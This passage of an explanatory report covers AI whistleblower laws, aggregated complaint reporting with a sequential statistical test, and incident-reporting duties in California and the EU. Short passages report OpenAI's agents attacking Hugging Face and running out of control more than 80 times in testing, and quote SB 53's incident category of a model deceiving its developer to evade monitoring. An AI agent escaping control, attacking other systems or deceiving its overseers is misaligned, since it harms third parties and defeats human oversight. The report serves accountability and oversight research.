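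Location is a more lasting problem. The companies that build the most advanced Western models employ many of their researchers in California. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if her employer identifies and dismisses her, she will probably have to rely on American law. She cannot be sure that SB 53 covers a report to a European regulator, because the law's list of recipients includes only American authorities and people inside the company. The tool's anonymity therefore matters more to her than the directive's legal protection.

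### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither had become law by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues considered the defence bill the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

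| Law | People protected | Dangers that break no law | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered employees; all employees for violations | Only catastrophic risks | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
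| EU directive, through Article 87 | Workers, contractors, applicants and others | Conduct that defeats a rule's purpose | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; contractors too in the defence bill | Substantial and specific dangers, including to national security | People inside and outside the company |

Sayidali and colleagues think the federal standard suits AI better than California's, because courts have not required whistleblowers to predict a catastrophe before they speak. They still see gaps in the bills. Their view deserves some caution because one of them, Karl Koch, also works with AI whistleblowers, but the standard has existed in federal law for decades. Companies are likely to raise the same objection as Gandhi, that a broader law invites more unfounded reports. Experience with government employees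 could help test this, though civil servants may behave differently from engineers who hold valuable shares.

### What companies promise their own staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can report concerns to managers, the legal team or an anonymous hotline, and the policy bans retaliation for reports made in good faith. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

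In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged using non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised that such clauses would not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that a clause existed. It also promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy.

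Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. The code covers the whole company and was not written for AI, so an engineer worried about a legal but dangerous model may not know whether the code protects her.

| Company | What it has published | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline | Leaves room for disputes over what staff may tell evaluators |
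| Anthropic | Promises on non-disparagement and anonymous reports, in its 2024 safety policy | The anonymous channel was for breaches of that policy |
| Google | A general ban on retaliation in its code of conduct | Centred on violations, not legal dangers |

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early, which is a common condition of employment and not a penalty for speaking. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, an employee who resigned publicly as he did could have lost shares for criticising the company. Coxon's loss still shows that a warning can be expensive even at a company that permits it.

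The October dismissals show that a detailed public policy does not prevent disputes. OpenAI could make its rules clearer by listing what staff may share with evaluators, who can approve exceptions, and how quickly they must decide. It could also have someone outside the management chain review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. This would also protect OpenAI, because an independent finding of misconduct would be more convincing than the company's own statement.

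### How often employees report, and what follows

There is no public count of how many AI company employees have made whistleblower reports. From 2027, California's attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports received from covered employees. The state's emergency office will also issue anonymised annual summaries of safety incidents from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Neither requirement makes companies publish how many reports they receive through their internal channels. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports its tool has received either.

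Even the Californian totals will be hard to interpret. If the attorney general receives three reports in a year, the companies may have few serious problems, or their staff may be afraid to report or unsure whether they qualify. Researchers could better distinguish these explanations if companies also published how many employees are covered, how many internal reports were made, how many of those led to a change, and how many of the people who made them left within a year. An anonymous staff survey could help estimate how many people had a concern but didn't raise it.

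Findings of retaliation are just as scarce. No court had publicly ruled on whether Beiermeister's dismissal or those of October 2026 were retaliatory when commentators cited them as evidence that staff needed better protection. The claims of retaliation are allegations, and a company's denial does not settle them.

Regulators can also act on information from sources other than whistleblowers. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The company also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint quotes a warning by current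 and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to support the claim that the danger was real, but it does not cite the warning as the source that revealed the attack.

If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Employees would be among the few people able to see whether the company was obeying the order. Breaking it would be illegal, so California's ordinary whistleblower law would protect any employee who reported a violation to the state.

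## Pooling individual reports into evidence about a system

A refused loan applicant, unlike an employee, sees only her own result. If she is 24, her refusal is weak evidence that the lender's software treats young people unfairly, because even a fair system will wrongly refuse some of them.

Pooling complaints from different people can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose under-25s make up 20% of the lender's applicants and everyone is equally willing to complain. If the software is fair, about 20% of complaints about wrongful refusals should come from under-25s. If it is biased against them, their share might be 50%. A single complaint is therefore 2.5 times as likely to come from an under-25 if the software is biased as if it is fair. If 20 people complain independently and ten of them are under 25, that result is about 87 times as likely with the biased software as with the fair software.

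One case can be enough to show a fault in a system if it reveals a rule that the software applies to everybody. Anyone who worked out how the Australian government had calculated one Robodebt demand had found the fault in many others, because the software had also averaged those people's annual income over 26 fortnights. Discrimination by a credit model is rarely so clear from one person's file.

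### How vaccine monitoring works

Patients in the United States can report health problems after a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies run. Manufacturers and health professionals have to report some problems. A report does not show that the vaccine caused the illness, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. Analysts therefore compare the number of reports with a baseline, usually the condition's past rate. If reports are unusually frequent, researchers investigate whether the vaccine is responsible. The agencies can warn the public or change their guidance.

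In early 2021, doctors published case studies of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The case studies could not show who was most at risk. Later analyses of pooled reports found that young men were most affected.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Its definition has three parts. The *evaluated system* is the one people report on, such as a lender's credit model. The *affected population* is everyone who can report, such as all the lender's applicants. The *administrator* collects and analyses the reports, and can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency.

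The administrator also ties particular patterns in the reports to actions. For example, a developer could commit to restoring an earlier version of a chatbot if many users reported the same dangerous behaviour, while a charity could start preparing a discrimination case. A developer can act fastest, but it can ignore the results or keep them secret. An outsider can put pressure on the developer, but may run out of money.

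As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI. One of their examples comes fairly close. A hospital system collected clinicians' comments on software that writes up medical appointments, and researchers later grouped the comments to find errors that could endanger patients. But they had no rule for raising an alarm as comments arrived. Chatbot companies collect far more feedback through their rating buttons, but have not said publicly what pattern of ratings would make them withdraw a model.

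Collecting complaints does little if nobody looks for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which have to respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing the complaints together. Their assessment may be too harsh, since the bureau has long said that complaints help it enforce the law.

Two smaller projects pooled people's experiences of a particular system. FairFare collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers. The data helped the drivers organise and influenced legislation. In a study by the non-profit Mozilla, volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. The recommendations were worst for non-English speakers. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

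### A test that runs as reports arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the affected population. The administrator sets a threshold, β, and the null hypothesis is that the group's share of the reports is less than β times its share of the population. If under-25s are 20% of applicants and β is 1.5, rejecting the null hypothesis requires convincing evidence that they send more than 30% of the reports.

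The administrator wants to check after every report, so as not to miss a problem for months. With an ordinary statistical test, frequent checking would greatly increase the risk of a false alarm. The sequential test therefore demands a larger excess. After *n* reports, it raises an alarm if the number from the group reaches

n·β·p + ½·√(2.07·n·ln(m·(2 + log₂ n)² / α))

Here *p* is the group's share of the population, *m* is the number of groups the administrator tracks, and α is the acceptable probability of ever flagging a group wrongly. The first term is the number of reports that the null hypothesis allows on average, and the second is a margin for chance.

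Suppose a charity tracks ten groups of loan applicants, accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm, and sets β at 1.5. Under-25s send half of the reports.

| Reports so far | From under-25s | Needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 52 |
| 118 | 59 | 59 |
| 200 | 100 | 91 |

The charity raises the alarm at the 118th report. It could stop there or continue monitoring the other groups. Tracking 115 groups instead of ten would raise the number needed after 100 reports only from 52 to 55. Small groups are harder to protect, because the test takes longer to detect the same relative excess in a group that sends few reports.

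A second version of the test works like a bet against the null hypothesis. The charity starts with an imaginary £1. In a simple form, its money grows by 35% with each report from an under-25 and shrinks by 15% with each report from anyone else. If under-25s really sent 30% of the reports, the gains and losses would balance on average, and the charity would have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. Across ten groups, the risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. If under-25s send half of the reports, the charity has about £107 after 68 reports and can raise the alarm. The version the researchers used adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

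The researchers also suggest comparing non-demographic groups, such as batches of a medicine, and an AI developer could compare versions of a model in the same way. If a new version handled 10% of conversations but drew 30% of complaints, the developer would have good reason to investigate before releasing it to everyone.

The administrator needs to know how large each group is, whichever groups are chosen. US authorities publish data on mortgage applicants' race, sex and age, but outsiders have no comparable figures for a chatbot's users.

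### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first ran the test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The US Food and Drug Administration added a warning about myocarditis to the vaccines in late June.

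This comparison makes the test look better than it is. The researchers chose myocarditis knowing that it was a real side effect, whereas an analyst in early 2021 would have had to monitor many conditions or wait for the doctors' case studies. An alarm would also only have started an investigation, which takes time.

No similar collection of complaints existed for mortgages, so the researchers simulated one from 2019 data on applications to three large US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in that year's approvals. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They tracked 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about who would complain. The table gives average results for the betting version over 100 runs. A relative risk of 1.70 means the first group flagged suffered such refusals 70% more often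 than the average applicant.

| Who complains | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who is refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups did suffer more harm on average, even when many complaints came from people the lender may have had good reason to refuse. But raising β modestly made the test much slower, so the researchers recommend starting with a low value and raising it as reports accumulate, which does not invalidate the test.

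A quicker version, whose guarantee against false alarms is only approximate, was less dependable. When β was 1.6 and most complaints came from people with weak finances, it stopped after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had suffered only 5% more harm than average. That figure was 47% when β was 1.4 and 58% when β was 1.8, so the 5% could be a misprint.

In the simulations, large shares of refused applicants complained. Real people may be far less willing to complain, as the 0.3% appeal rate for HealthCare.gov plans suggests. If 1% of refused applicants complained, collecting 519 reports would take 51,900 refusals. A large lender might refuse that many applicants within a reasonable time, but a small one might never reach that number.

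### Uneven reporting and organised campaigns

A group can send many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. The 2025 paper relates the two in a simple equation:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative risk × relative willingness to report

Relative willingness is the number of reports per wrongful refusal in the group, divided by the same figure for all applicants. The reports counted include mistaken ones from people the lender was right to refuse.

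In the loan example, the alarm indicates that the left side is more than 1.5. If under-25s send at most 1.25 times as many reports per wrongful refusal as applicants in general, their relative risk is at least 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.2, which means they are wrongly refused at least 20% more often than average. If they might send twice as many reports, the minimum falls to 0.75, and the alarm is no longer evidence of bias.

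The reports cannot show how willing each group is to complain, so Dai and colleagues recommend assuming a plausible maximum and setting β accordingly. For the vaccines, they assumed that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, so they started with β at 2. This protects against false alarms, but the test could still miss serious discrimination against a group that rarely complains.

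An organised campaign can also distort the test's result. Suppose the lender is fair, and 20 of the first 100 reports come from under-25s, as expected. Members of an online forum for young people then send 60 more. Under-25s account for 80 of the 160 reports, more than the 76 needed to trigger an alarm. Somebody who wanted to protect the lender could instead flood the charity with reports from older people.

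The standard version of the test assumes that reports are independent, which is not true of reports from a coordinated campaign. The 2025 paper says other sequential methods can relax this assumption, but the researchers did not try the test on coordinated reports. In the later proposal, Dai and colleagues call attempts to game the system a serious concern and mention "review bombing", in which crowds post hostile reviews. They think the size of the problem will become clear only once a system is in use, and suggest that administrators could verify some of the reports.

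Verification would help against invented complaints, but it would not show whether real complainants are typical. The 170 French drivers who complained about Uber did so as an organised group, and Uber really had made it hard for them to request their data. In the loan example, the lender's records could resolve most of the doubt, because they show how often it refused comparable applicants of different ages. An alarm is therefore best used as grounds for demanding those records.

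### Databases of news events

The AI Incident Database is much better known than any of these proposals, but it has a different purpose. Anyone can submit an incident, and most entries describe news events, which can involve any AI system. Entry 1075, for instance, concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI-related headlines from around the world.

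Analysts can count these entries by type or severity, but they cannot calculate failure rates from the counts, because the entries cover many different systems and the databases do not record how many people used each one without trouble. If the number of entries doubles, AI may be failing more often or journalists may be writing about it more. The New Orleans entry is about what the police did with the software, so it would not help a developer find an error in the software itself. The databases are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Piao and colleagues used one this way when they compared incidents with companies' rules on flaw reports.

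Social media can be a crude substitute for pooled reports. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts helped OpenAI see how widespread the complaints were before the April 2025 rollback. Posts about a fault spread more easily when it is funny or shocking and affects many people, so a chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice in one language would probably attract much less attention.

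### Incident reports under SB 53

California's SB 53 created an official place to send reports as well as protecting whistleblowers. Frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents to the office too. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

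- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's position is that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if one of the other conditions applies. This leaves out many near misses, which the state could learn from before anyone is harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for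 Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm.

A member of the public must explain why an incident qualifies, which is difficult without inside information. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The route does not help most people who object to an AI system's decision. Critics of the law told CalMatters (2025) that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out racism and sexism, and that it does not cover systems governments use to score people or accuse them of fraud.

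The state has not yet published figures on how many people use this channel. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, gives no counts, and individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. The annual summaries due from 2027 will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so they may leave out reports from the public that nobody read. There is no public evidence that a report through the portal has changed a model.

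California may widen the duty. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on expanded incident reporting. The resulting recommendations include more incident reporting and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, but they have not changed the law (Governor of California, press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also argue in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

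New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but there is no general federal duty to report incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it matters to investors, and that state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour causes neither such an incident nor a data leak.

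### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Act's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's and includes death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by hiring software could therefore qualify.

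The developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The developer must also investigate and take corrective action, so a report should at least lead to an examination of the system.

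Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, this duty depends on the postponed high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU does not appear to have published how many reports either duty has produced, or what changed as a result.

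Article 73 works best for an event that somebody notices, such as a death. A developer could miss discrimination that shows only across thousands of decisions, since no single refusal would look like a serious incident. Complaints under Article 85 could help reveal it. If a market surveillance authority recorded complainants' ages and obtained the age profile of all applicants from the lender, it could run the same test as the charity. The act does not require any authority to do so.
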